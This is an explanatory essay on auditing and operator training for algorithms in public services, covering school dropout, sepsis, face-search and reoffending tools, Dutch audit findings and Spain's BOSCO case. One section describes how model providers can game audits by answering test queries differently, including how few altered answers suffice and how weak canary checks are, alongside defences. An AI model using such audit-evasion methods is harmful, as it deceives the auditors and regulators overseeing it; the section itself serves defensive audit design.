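# Algorithms in public services: independent audit and operator training as forms of oversight

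## What are the two proposals, and what kinds of error is each meant to catch?

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide which students need extra support, which patients a nurse should check, whose face resembles a suspect's and how likely a defendant is to offend again. Some of these algorithms are short formulas that an official could work out by hand. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past records. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, count both as public-sector algorithms because either can inform or carry out a government action.

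Algorithms used in public services make mistakes, and two proposals for limiting the harm come up repeatedly. One is independent audit, in which someone who neither built nor uses the algorithm checks it against stated criteria. The other is to train the staff who work with the algorithm, so that they know when it is likely to fail and can depart from its output.

### From the developer to the person affected

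In Wisconsin's schools, the developer and the agency are the same body. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to estimate whether each student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. The estimate draws on more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Each student receives a green, yellow or red label, and high-school counselors use the results to sort students entering ninth grade. The department suggests that if a high-risk student has poor attendance, the school can choose a programme that improves attendance. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023) was written by students who learned that the system existed only halfway through their second-to-last year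 of high school.

The algorithm in the hospital example comes from a commercial vendor, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which early treatment saves lives. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released the second version in 2022 and that about 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. A nurse or doctor then decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

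In the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the chain for British police starts with the firm Cognitec, which supplied a face-search algorithm, and continues through the Home Office to a trained operator and then an investigating officer. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) describes the use in the Netherlands of OXREC, a reoffending score developed by Oxford University. It says a probation officer may adopt the score, or depart from it with reasons, before advising the prosecutor and the court.

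The counselor, the nurse, the police searcher and the probation officer are *operators*, public employees who receive an algorithm's output and act on it. An *override* is an operator's decision that departs from the output. A nurse can override the sepsis model by dismissing an alert or by treating a patient for whom no alert has sounded.

An auditor stands outside the chain, and how much an auditor can find depends on *audit access*. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets them read the code, the formula or the model's parameters. An auditor may also obtain outcome data, the records of what later happened to the people scored. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, say the agency's policies and the data used to build the tool are also worth examining. Much of the successful scrutiny they reviewed was fairly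 simple, such as reporters examining a system's purpose, inputs and outputs.

Auditors can be more or less independent. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) neither built the police face search nor uses it, but the Home Office commissioned its test of the system. Wong and colleagues mostly worked at institutions tied to the health systems they studied, so they were independent of Epic but not of the hospitals.

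### Three ways to count mistakes

In this invented example, a tool scores 1,000 students, of whom 200 will not graduate on time. It gives 200 students a risk of 75% and flags them, and gives the other 800 a risk of 10%.

| Stated risk | Flagged? | Students | Did not graduate on time | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Yes | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 10% | No | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

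The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool flags. Here the tool flagged 80 of the 800 students who graduated on time, so the rate is 10%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Of the 200 students flagged, 120 did not graduate on time, so the value is 60%, and the other 80 are the same mistaken flags counted in the false positive rate. A student who would graduate on time cares about the false positive rate, while a counselor looking at a list of flagged names needs the positive predictive value.

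*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual rates. Of the 800 students with a stated risk of 10%, 80 (10%) failed to graduate on time. Of those with a stated risk of 75%, only 60% failed to do so. The tool is well calibrated at the bottom of its range but overstates risk at the top.

Positive predictive value is much lower when a condition is rare. Suppose a condition affects 20 people in 1,000, and a tool still flags 60% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. The tool will flag 12 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. Its positive predictive value drops from 60% to about 11%, although the tool is no worse.

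Sepsis alerts have this problem. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the Epic model with its alerts switched off on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen alert threshold, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and had a false positive rate of about 12%. Its positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. That calculation counts each stay once, using its highest score. When the predictions were assessed hour by hour, the ratio rose to 24 false alerts for every true one, which is probably closer to what a nurse would experience with the alerts switched on.

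The same arithmetic explains why two conflicting descriptions of DEWS are both fair. The student writers in The Markup called it "often wrong", whereas Perdomo and colleagues concluded that it sorts students accurately by risk. About 70% of the students in its high-risk group graduated on time, compared with roughly 90% of students statewide. So most students in the group graduated on time, but a student in it was about three times as likely as the average student to miss on-time graduation.

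### Four kinds of error

Rates like these measure how often a tool is wrong but not why. The cause matters for oversight because only some causes are visible to the operator.

A *coding fault* means that the software computes something other than what its designers specified. For example, the Dutch probation services' software had swapped OXREC's formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. If the screen shows 34% when the correct figure is 39%, an officer has no reason to suspect an error, because 34% is an ordinary score. An auditor with the code and the published formula can find the fault by working through a few cases. An auditor with outcome data can find signs of it in a large number of cases, because the predicted and actual rates will differ.

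Operators sometimes get around a coding fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is a study of call workers who decided whether reports of possible child neglect warranted an investigation. A glitch had caused their tool to show misestimated risk scores in some cases. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the faulty inputs concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and the workers could look up the correct history themselves. They could get around the fault because they had access to the underlying records, which a worker who saw only the score would not have had.

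A tool may also work as designed and still go wrong because its developers built it on a different population from the one it is used on. OXREC's weights, for instance, come from Swedish prisoners, but Dutch officers apply it to people who have never been to prison. Hospital data give a cleaner measurement of how much place matters. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems and calculated the alert threshold a hospital would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each system had already tuned the model on its own past patients, so the gap reflects differences in both the patients and the tuned models. A nurse at either hospital could not tell from one patient what a score of 25 means there.

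*A higher error rate for one group* is just as hard to see from a single case. DIGIT reported that, in certain circumstances, the police face search had a false positive rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. An operator who sees one wrong candidate on the screen can't tell from it that the rates differ. To discover the pattern, someone has to collect many results, sort them by group and compare the rates.

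Comparing groups also requires more than a single accuracy figure for each. Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS was more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but that this difference could lead schools to prioritize White students over non-White students who were equally at risk.

All these errors are also harder for operators to catch because they seldom learn how a case turned out, and experience teaches little without that feedback. A counselor who reads a score at the start of ninth grade must wait four years to learn the outcome, and Dutch probation officers often never hear whether someone reoffended.

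The fourth kind of error is *a single unusual case*, in which the tool's inputs leave out a fact that matters. For example, a student who missed two months of school while recovering from surgery, and is now back and doing well, can have the same attendance record as a student who is disengaging from school. The counselor can learn the difference in a five-minute conversation. An auditor with the whole state's records will probably never find it, because the student is one row among tens of thousands and the reason for the absence is not in the data.

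Independent audit is meant to catch *systematic faults*, such as coding faults, population mismatches and group differences. These affect many cases in the same way, and each case may look normal on its own. Operator training is aimed mainly at errors in unusual cases, where the operator can observe evidence in person that the database doesn't contain.

The division is useful but imperfect, because some weaknesses both recur and can be recognised on the spot. These are *failure cases*, meaning kinds of person, input or situation in which the tool is known to be less reliable. For example, the sepsis model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan about 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that window. A nurse can easily check whether a blood count has come back, but has to know that it matters, which someone can only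 find out by studying many patients.

### Where the proposals came from

A well-known call for audit is *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which recommended that agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, announced the report on 18 October 2017. The recommendation covered both vendors' products and in-house tools, with the fallback that "at a minimum they should be available for public auditing, testing, and review". Read strictly, this is a demand for withdrawal, with audit as the minimum acceptable alternative. "Black box" here means closed to outside review, whereas black-box access is a way of testing a tool from the outside.

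The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*, a commentary published with the report, pointed to teachers in Texas who had successfully sued their school district over a secret and deeply flawed evaluation algorithm. It compared algorithms in high-stakes settings to new drugs, which must go through trials before release and monitoring afterwards. It also conceded that nobody yet had established methods for assessing such systems in use, and the report made auditing standards a separate recommendation.

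The case for training draws on older work in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers who watched pilots and control-room staff found that people often supervise automatic systems badly. They called the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse passes over a deteriorating patient because no alert has sounded. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes stop trusting it even when it is right. Training therefore has to teach operators when to be suspicious of a tool and when to trust it.

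### The case for each

One argument for audit is that an algorithm can replicate its flaws across contexts and over time, as Levy and colleagues note, whereas a counselor with poor judgment affects one school. The Dutch coding fault lasted from 2018 until inspectors examined the software in 2025. Nobody handling individual cases could have found it, and a vendor or agency that could have looked has little incentive to search for faults in its own tool. A single audit, if the agency acts on it, can correct every later decision. Another argument is fairness to the person scored. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, argued in remarks reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government* that people deserve the same due process for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. Crawford added that agencies can disclose how a system performs without disclosing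 its code.

Training is meant to catch the mistakes that remain after a tool has passed its audit. In the invented example, 80 of the 200 flagged students did not need the flag. An auditor can report that number, but only the operator can identify those students, because it has to be done one at a time with the student present. The problem is worse with the sepsis alerts, most of which are false even with the improved model. Wong and colleagues suggested bedside checks by nurses and short team meetings to separate the true alerts from the rest. Training can also begin while a vendor still refuses to open its product to outsiders, provided that the agency knows enough about the tool's weaknesses to teach operators about them. The inspectors found that the Dutch probation services had not given officers enough explanation of OXREC to judge when its score was less reliable.

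## How does an independent audit find a fault, and how much access does it need?

An audit compares an algorithm with a standard, so the auditor has to settle on the standard first. The auditor then gets access to the tool, tests it, compares its outputs with what later happened to the people it scored, and reports the results. If the agency fixes the tool, the auditor tests it again. How much an audit finds depends mainly on what the auditor is allowed to see and how many cases there are to examine.

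### Fixing the criteria

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that software is exact, but laws and policies are often vague, sometimes on purpose. Before an audit can begin, someone has to turn a rule such as "do not discriminate" into something measurable. They might require that two groups' false positive rates differ by no more than two percentage points, or that the tool be equally accurate for both groups. A tool can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the way DEWS could disadvantage non-White students.

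The auditor should also write down the criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor can easily settle on a measure that the tool happens to pass.

According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms. The Court, the national audit office, therefore drew one up in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes the result as a framework for everything from simple rules to machine learning. Its standards cover governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general IT controls, such as who can log in to a system and who can change it. An accurate tool can therefore fail the audit because a former employee's password still works. The 2022 audit also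 examined ethics.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Rieke and colleagues want the public to know that a system exists, what it is for and what data it relies on before anyone turns to technical methods, because people can't ask to audit a tool they have never heard of. Public documents can also point an auditor to possible faults. A published study of OXREC, for example, would give an auditor reason to check whether weights based on Swedish prisoners suit Dutch offenders.

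Agencies and vendors hold unpublished material, such as training data, design notes and the results of their own tests. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to this material "outside-the-box access". They argue that it helps auditors decide what to test, because a shortcut the developers took can point to a weakness in the product.

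*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access yields evidence about the specific tool, and an auditor can query software repeatedly. How much the auditor can learn this way depends on whether they already know the right answers. To test a face search, the auditor can submit photographs of people whose identity is certain and count the wrong matches. To look for a coding fault, the auditor can calculate a few scores by hand from the published formula and compare them with the tool's. But no one yet knows whether a 12-year-old will drop out of school. An auditor testing a dropout score can increase the absences entered for a student and see how the score changes, or check whether the tool flags one group more often, but cannot measure how often the flags are wrong.

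Outcome data supply those error rates but seldom reveal the cause. Suppose a tool predicts that 30% of a group will reoffend and only 20% do. The developers may have fitted the tool to a higher-risk population, or a programmer may have entered a weight wrongly, and the figures would look the same either way. The auditor needs white-box access to tell which happened.

Interviews with operators add information missing from the files. Operators can describe the cases in which they overrode the tool, such as the student who was back at school after surgery, and say whether colleagues use it as the manual prescribes. They are a poor source on error rates because each sees few cases.

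| Access | Coding fault | Built on a different population | Higher error rate for one group | Single unusual case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | No, but a published formula supplies right answers for a test | A warning sign, if the developers describe the original population | Only if someone has published rates by group | May show which facts the tool ignores |
| Black-box | Yes, if the auditor can work out the correct output | Only with local test cases whose answers the auditor knows | Yes with known answers; otherwise only different rates of flagging | Only if the auditor happens to try it |
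| White-box | Yes, by comparison with the specification | No: the weights are visible, but not whether they suit local people | May show that the tool uses race or a substitute for it, but not the error rates | Shows which facts the tool cannot take into account |
| Outcome data | Signs of a fault, but not its location | Yes: predicted and actual rates differ | Yes, with enough cases and a record of each person's group | No |
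| Interviews with operators | Rarely, unless operators can check the inputs | Hints | Rarely | Yes |

### Why reading the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue that source code, which transparency campaigners often ask for, would reveal less than they expect. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, went undetected for two years in code that anyone could read. It came from a common programming error, but the best commercial software for detecting such errors missed it. A program may also behave differently depending on the time of day or what other software the machine is running. In machine learning, the source code contains the method by which the computer learned, not the rule it learned. To see that rule, an auditor needs the trained model's parameters, and even then may not be able to interpret them.

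An auditor who runs the program instead can test only a fraction of the possible inputs. Even if each of the 40 or so features in DEWS could take only two values, there would be more than a trillion combinations. Testing some of them cannot establish what the tool would do with the rest, even inputs that differ only slightly from those tested. Testing also doesn't make clear why the tool produced a result. If two similar students receive very different scores, the programmer may have written a special rule for one of them, the two may fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, or the tool may be oversensitive to small changes.

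Kroll and colleagues find that reading the code and testing it work better together. If the code applies one rule to students who attended less than 90% of school days and another to everyone else, an auditor who has read it knows to try attendance rates just below, at and just above 90%. An auditor without the code might never try those values. If the code treats everyone within a range identically, an auditor who has read it also knows that trying one student from that range is enough.

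Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large modern models. They argue that an auditor with only black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately and learns little about how to repair a fault. The auditor's choice of inputs can also skew the result. An auditor who has an image-recognition model's parameters can calculate which small changes to a picture are most likely to cause a mistake, instead of searching by trial and error. This advantage matters for auditing a police face search, but hardly at all for auditing a formula with a dozen inputs.

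Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues' examples support Google to the extent that code alone is weak evidence, but they do not support withholding the code, because an auditor who has it can still run every black-box test and can choose better ones.

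In government, the obstacle is often commercial or legal rather than technical. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) found that the algorithms in its first audit were open to analysis, but warned that agencies could become dependent on outside suppliers, who may hold the rights to the software and go to court to keep it secret.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a tool wrongly flags 10% of one group and 15% of another. Only people who truly lacked the outcome count. The auditor also has to decide how much bad luck to tolerate. Testing at the 5% level means that if the two rates were really equal, the audit would report a difference only one time in 20. A power of 80% means that if the rates really are 10% and 15%, the audit will detect a difference four times in five. The standard formula then gives the number of people needed in each group:

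(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results in the two groups vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap between the rates, so small gaps need large samples to detect. For rates of 10% and 12.5%, the auditor would need about 2,500 people per group. For the rates in the police face search, 0.04% and 5.5%, about 140 per group would be enough.

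These numbers include only people who did not have the outcome. In the invented school example, 80% of students graduated on time, so an auditor would need the records of about 854 students from each group to find 683 who graduated on time.

An operator cannot match this. Suppose a counselor sees 50 students from each group in a year, all of whom will graduate on time. On average, there would be 5 false alarms in one group and 7.5 in the other. In about 27% of years, the group with the lower rate would by chance have at least as many false alarms as the other. The counselor would need almost 14 years to see 683 such students from each group, and would have to find out how each of them fared.

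People who work with a machine every day can miss even lethal faults. Kroll and colleagues cite a radiation-treatment device that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug caused the device to give patients unsafe doses in six accidents, and three people died. The commission that reviewed the accidents blamed overconfidence among engineers and operators, who failed to recognise the problem even after several of them.

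### Missing and misleading outcomes

Even with a large sample, auditors can't measure a tool's accuracy if nobody recorded the outcomes. Dutch police use a tool called iTrechter, which compares readings from number-plate cameras and other sensors with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car fits a profile, officers on the motorway decide from experience whether to follow up the "hit". The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) found that the police do not track what the hits lead to. They therefore can't establish how many hits officers follow up or how many of those produce a result, so nobody can calculate the tool's positive predictive value. The team does adjust its profiles based on experience, which is a weak guide to how often hits produce results.

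The remedy for missing outcomes is to record them from the first day. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that evidence for later oversight must be part of a system's design, because tools that developers add afterwards are much less powerful.

Even complete records can mislead an auditor, because the decision may change the outcome. In the invented example, the tool flagged 200 students, of whom 120 were not going to graduate on time. If support from counselors works for 30 of the 120, the records will show only 90 failures among the 200. The tool will then look worse because the support worked: its positive predictive value falls from 60% to 45%, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to about 13%. Records can also make a tool look better than it is. If police search only the cars that a tool flags, they will find contraband only in flagged cars, and the tool will appear to have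 missed nothing.

Auditors have several ways around this. They can run the tool silently, as the Boston researchers did with the sepsis model, but that withholds help that might have worked. They can test it on records from before the agency adopted it, though those records may describe a different population. Or they can have officials check a random sample of people regardless of the score, but random checks intrude on people whom nobody suspects.

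### When a tool behaves differently under test

Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and the supplier of an algorithm could do something similar. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform deliberately changing its answers to a regulator to pass the audit, without changing its answers to other users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says an advantage of black-box audits is that their results reflect how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor is querying the same system as everybody else.

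Very little cheating is enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, analyse a test that compares how often a tool gives two groups a positive decision. They prove that a provider must change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers in order to pass, rounded up to a whole number. Suppose the permitted gap is 5 percentage points, the true gap is 6, and the auditor submits 400 cases, 200 from each group. The provider needs to change only two answers. If one group had only 50 cases, a single answer could be enough.

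One defence is to include cases for which the auditor already knows the tool's genuine answer, which Godinot and colleagues call canaries. If the provider alters only two answers among 400, however, an auditor using 20 canaries would catch it less than 10% of the time, even if the provider could not tell which cases were canaries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors use what they know about the correct answers, and judge a tool suspicious if its answers depart too far from them. They show that this knowledge has to be private, because a provider can tailor its answers to a public dataset.

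Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which cases the auditor is checking. The auditor sends the provider a much larger set of cases, say 10,000, and the provider has to answer all of them. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval then lets the auditor collect the answers to 400 without the provider learning which 400. An additional check can stop the provider from changing its answers midway. To be confident of passing, a provider has to falsify many more answers than before, which makes the auditor more likely to notice. The method works without changing the model, but a regulator must have the power to impose it.

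The incidents of such cheating that Godinot and colleagues recount come from commercial platforms. For example, according to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made the problem look smaller than it was. In public services, a school district has less to gain from such cheating, but a vendor with contracts at stake has a comparable motive.

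Public agencies' records also give auditors an easy source of test cases with known results. An auditor can take a random sample of scores that operators received last month, submit the same data again and look for differences. This works as long as the records are genuine. Kroll and colleagues warn that anyone with access to a log can rewrite it like any other file, which is why organisations often send sensitive logs to a separate, restricted system.

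### Proving something about a model without disclosing it

An agency can also use cryptography to prove that it followed its own rule. Kroll and colleagues compare this to using a sealed envelope. Before using a tool, the agency publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters computed from the software. Nobody can work out the software from the string, but if the agency later gives the software to a court, the court can confirm that it exactly matches the version used to compute the string.

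The agency can make similar commitments to each person's data and to each decision. It then adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. This proof shows that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision, and anyone can check it without opening the three envelopes. The technique can also prove some other properties, such as that a person's score would have been the same if their recorded gender had been different.

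This approach guarantees that an agency applies its rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. It is useful against an agency that makes arbitrary exceptions or quietly changes the rule after a complaint, but it doesn't reveal a coding fault that was there from the start. If the Dutch probation services had sealed the software in which OXREC's formulas were swapped, every proof would still have passed.

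Later work has moved from consistency to fairness, and Godinot and colleagues describe several examples. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) proposed zero-knowledge proofs that a developer trained a decision tree fairly. Franzese and colleagues (2025) devised certificates that verify fairness on the data a model receives once it is in use, which would make it harder for a provider to behave fairly only during the audit. Most such methods require the provider to take part and can take a lot of computing. An alternative is to run the model on secure hardware, but then the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

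All of this assumes the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits in which several parties pool their results and some may be lying. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the parties added up their figures correctly, but not that the figures were the model's real answers.

### Scope, standards and re-testing

An agency that commissions its own audit can steer the result by choosing which version of the tool the auditor tests, which groups are compared, or whether the audit covers how staff use the tool. One remedy is to let an outsider make these choices. For its 2022 review, the Netherlands Court of Audit selected the algorithms itself. It looked for tools with a large effect on citizens and a high risk of irresponsible use, and for a range of types and policy areas.

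Casper and colleagues add that auditors should always disclose what access they had and what methods they used. A finding of "no evidence of bias" is weaker if auditors only ran 400 black-box queries than if they studied the code and five years of outcomes.

Casper and colleagues also found that, as of January 2024, AI audits had no widely adopted norms. An agency that wants a clean report can therefore look for an undemanding auditor. Casper and colleagues suggest learning from financial auditing in the United States, where registered auditors must follow common standards and the law restricts conflicts of interest. The Dutch framework is a first step toward common criteria. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* recommends that audit teams combine several disciplines, since the work covers law and IT management as well as statistics.

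An audit's findings apply to the version the auditor tested. Kroll and colleagues describe how US election officials had voting software certified but then, in many cases, used uncertified updated versions to get new functions or bug fixes. A repair is also an update, and it may introduce a new fault. Good practice in software engineering is to run a fixed set of test cases after every change. For an audited tool, that set should include the cases that exposed the original fault. If the agency has published a commitment to the version that passed, an inspector can check whether that version is still in use.

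### What the Dutch audit office found

Three of the nine algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) met all the basic requirements. One decides whether a person is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks the regularity of benefit payments. The last two do fairly mechanical work, but the first shows that a tool that makes consequential decisions can pass.

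The other six failed, three of them on several counts. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs and could not itself verify that the algorithm worked correctly. The Netherlands Court of Audit said this could lead to discrimination. The migration service had also outsourced its tool, and neither body had agreed with its supplier on who was responsible for what. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. At six of the nine organisations, managers did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

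Many of these findings concern missing safeguards rather than measured errors. The police had not checked the forecasts for bias, so we don't know whether they were biased. An audit of safeguards is quicker than a study of outcomes and can cover very different tools with one set of questions, but it does not measure a tool's false positive rate.

The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The Court also cautioned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

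The Court has audited algorithms every year since, but only a small share of those in use. The Algemene Rekenkamer surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, published in October 2024. It found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of around half of them, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. About 120 were in regular use. State secretary Szabó (2025) told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that the Court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. At that pace, auditing the 120 would take 40 years. Szabó added that the organisations concerned already knew which three would be examined. Announced audits like these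 are easier to prepare for than unannounced ones.

In its 2026 report the Algemene Rekenkamer audited the police again, this time examining iTrechter. It checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or in part. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had not carried out the data-protection assessment that the law requires. In written answers to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), the auditors said that about half the profiles they examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data involved.

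The auditors also found that the police justify the characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral-looking profile picks out one group more often because members of that group share the behaviour the profile targets. Measuring this would require comparing hits and their results across groups, but the police were not recording the results.

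## Do trade secrets, security or the risk of gaming justify limits on access?

Agencies and vendors that refuse access to an algorithm usually argue that opening it would destroy the vendor's investment, help attackers, or let people adjust their answers to get a better score. They may add that the records are private, or that a small agency cannot afford an audit. The strength of these objections depends on who would get access. Public release lets anyone read the code, including competitors and hackers. In a confidential audit, a named auditor examines the code or the records under a duty of secrecy and publishes only the findings.

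### What agencies could hand over

Obstacles other than secrecy also limit access. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, in fields such as policing, bail and child welfare. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them both the algorithm, including its factors and weights, and substantial detail about how its developers built it.

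Brauneis and Goodman found that many agencies had never created or kept suitable records, and had not insisted that vendors disclose anything. Vendors' claims of trade secrecy were also a barrier. Their records requests covered a handful of products and are now old, so they can't show how common the problem is today. But they show that defeating a secrecy claim may achieve little if the agency has no records to release.

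### Spain's electricity subsidy

The Spanish government refused to release the code it held for BOSCO, the software that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. According to the Supreme Court judgment that settled the dispute, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the government put BOSCO into service in November 2017. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. Rejected applicants usually get no reasons. Training the company's staff would do little to protect applicants, because the staff cannot override the result.

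Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies, began to suspect errors after rejected applicants contacted it. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, one was a retired widow who qualified regardless of income, but BOSCO turned her down after an income test. Civio also told the court that BOSCO required a form of consent from large families that the rules did not.

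It is harder to say how many people lost the subsidy because of such errors. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received it, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the software, a complicated application process and poor information about rejections, so the shortfall does not measure BOSCO's error rate.

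In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and any other documents explaining how BOSCO worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that the council rejected the ministry's security arguments but accepted its claim to intellectual property. Civio sued, and lost in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024.

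The lower courts relied heavily on a report by the official who ran the ministry's computer systems. BOSCO connects to databases holding tax records and information about disability and gender-based violence. The official warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw unknown to the ministry or its software suppliers. Antivirus tools would not recognise the attack, and the attacker would have time to copy or alter the data. The appeal court added that anyone wrongly refused could still challenge the individual decision, so decisions remained subject to the law whether or not outsiders saw the code.

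On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings. It accepted that copyright protects BOSCO and that disclosing source code makes a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But Spanish law requires a judge to weigh such harms against the public interest in access, and the lower courts had not done so. The judges reasoned that disclosing any program's code carries this security risk, so if the risk alone justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain code from the state. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and the government had published the code of its own Covid contact-tracing app.

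The judges observed that copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment. That reason is weak when the state has created a program to carry out its own legal duties and is not competing in a market. They answered the argument about individual challenges by noting that an applicant who gets no reasons struggles to recognise an error, and that an automated error is repeated across many cases. Access to the code was more important because Spain had no independent authority to check such software. The ministry's description of how BOSCO was supposed to work could not establish that the code followed the law.

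That last point applies to the faults Civio was looking for. BOSCO is meant to translate published eligibility rules into code, so a reader can compare the two line by line. Civio had reported errors without seeing the code but could not tell how many others remained.

### The order and what followed

The Tribunal Supremo declared that Civio has a right of access to BOSCO's source code and ordered the administration to provide it. The order attaches no conditions to Civio's access. It does not require the government to publish the code for everyone, although summaries of the ruling often state that the court ordered the government to "release" it.

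In their reasoning, the judges suggest that conditions such as a ban on sharing the code, a signed promise of limited use or a duty of confidentiality could easily reduce the risk of commercial misuse, but the order does not include any of these. The ruling requires transparency about automated decisions that affect people's rights. It holds that this may sometimes mean access to the source code, but does not establish a general right to it.

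Although Civio won its case, it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. The case files listed in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis and use cases that the council ordered the ministry to hand over in 2019, but not the code.

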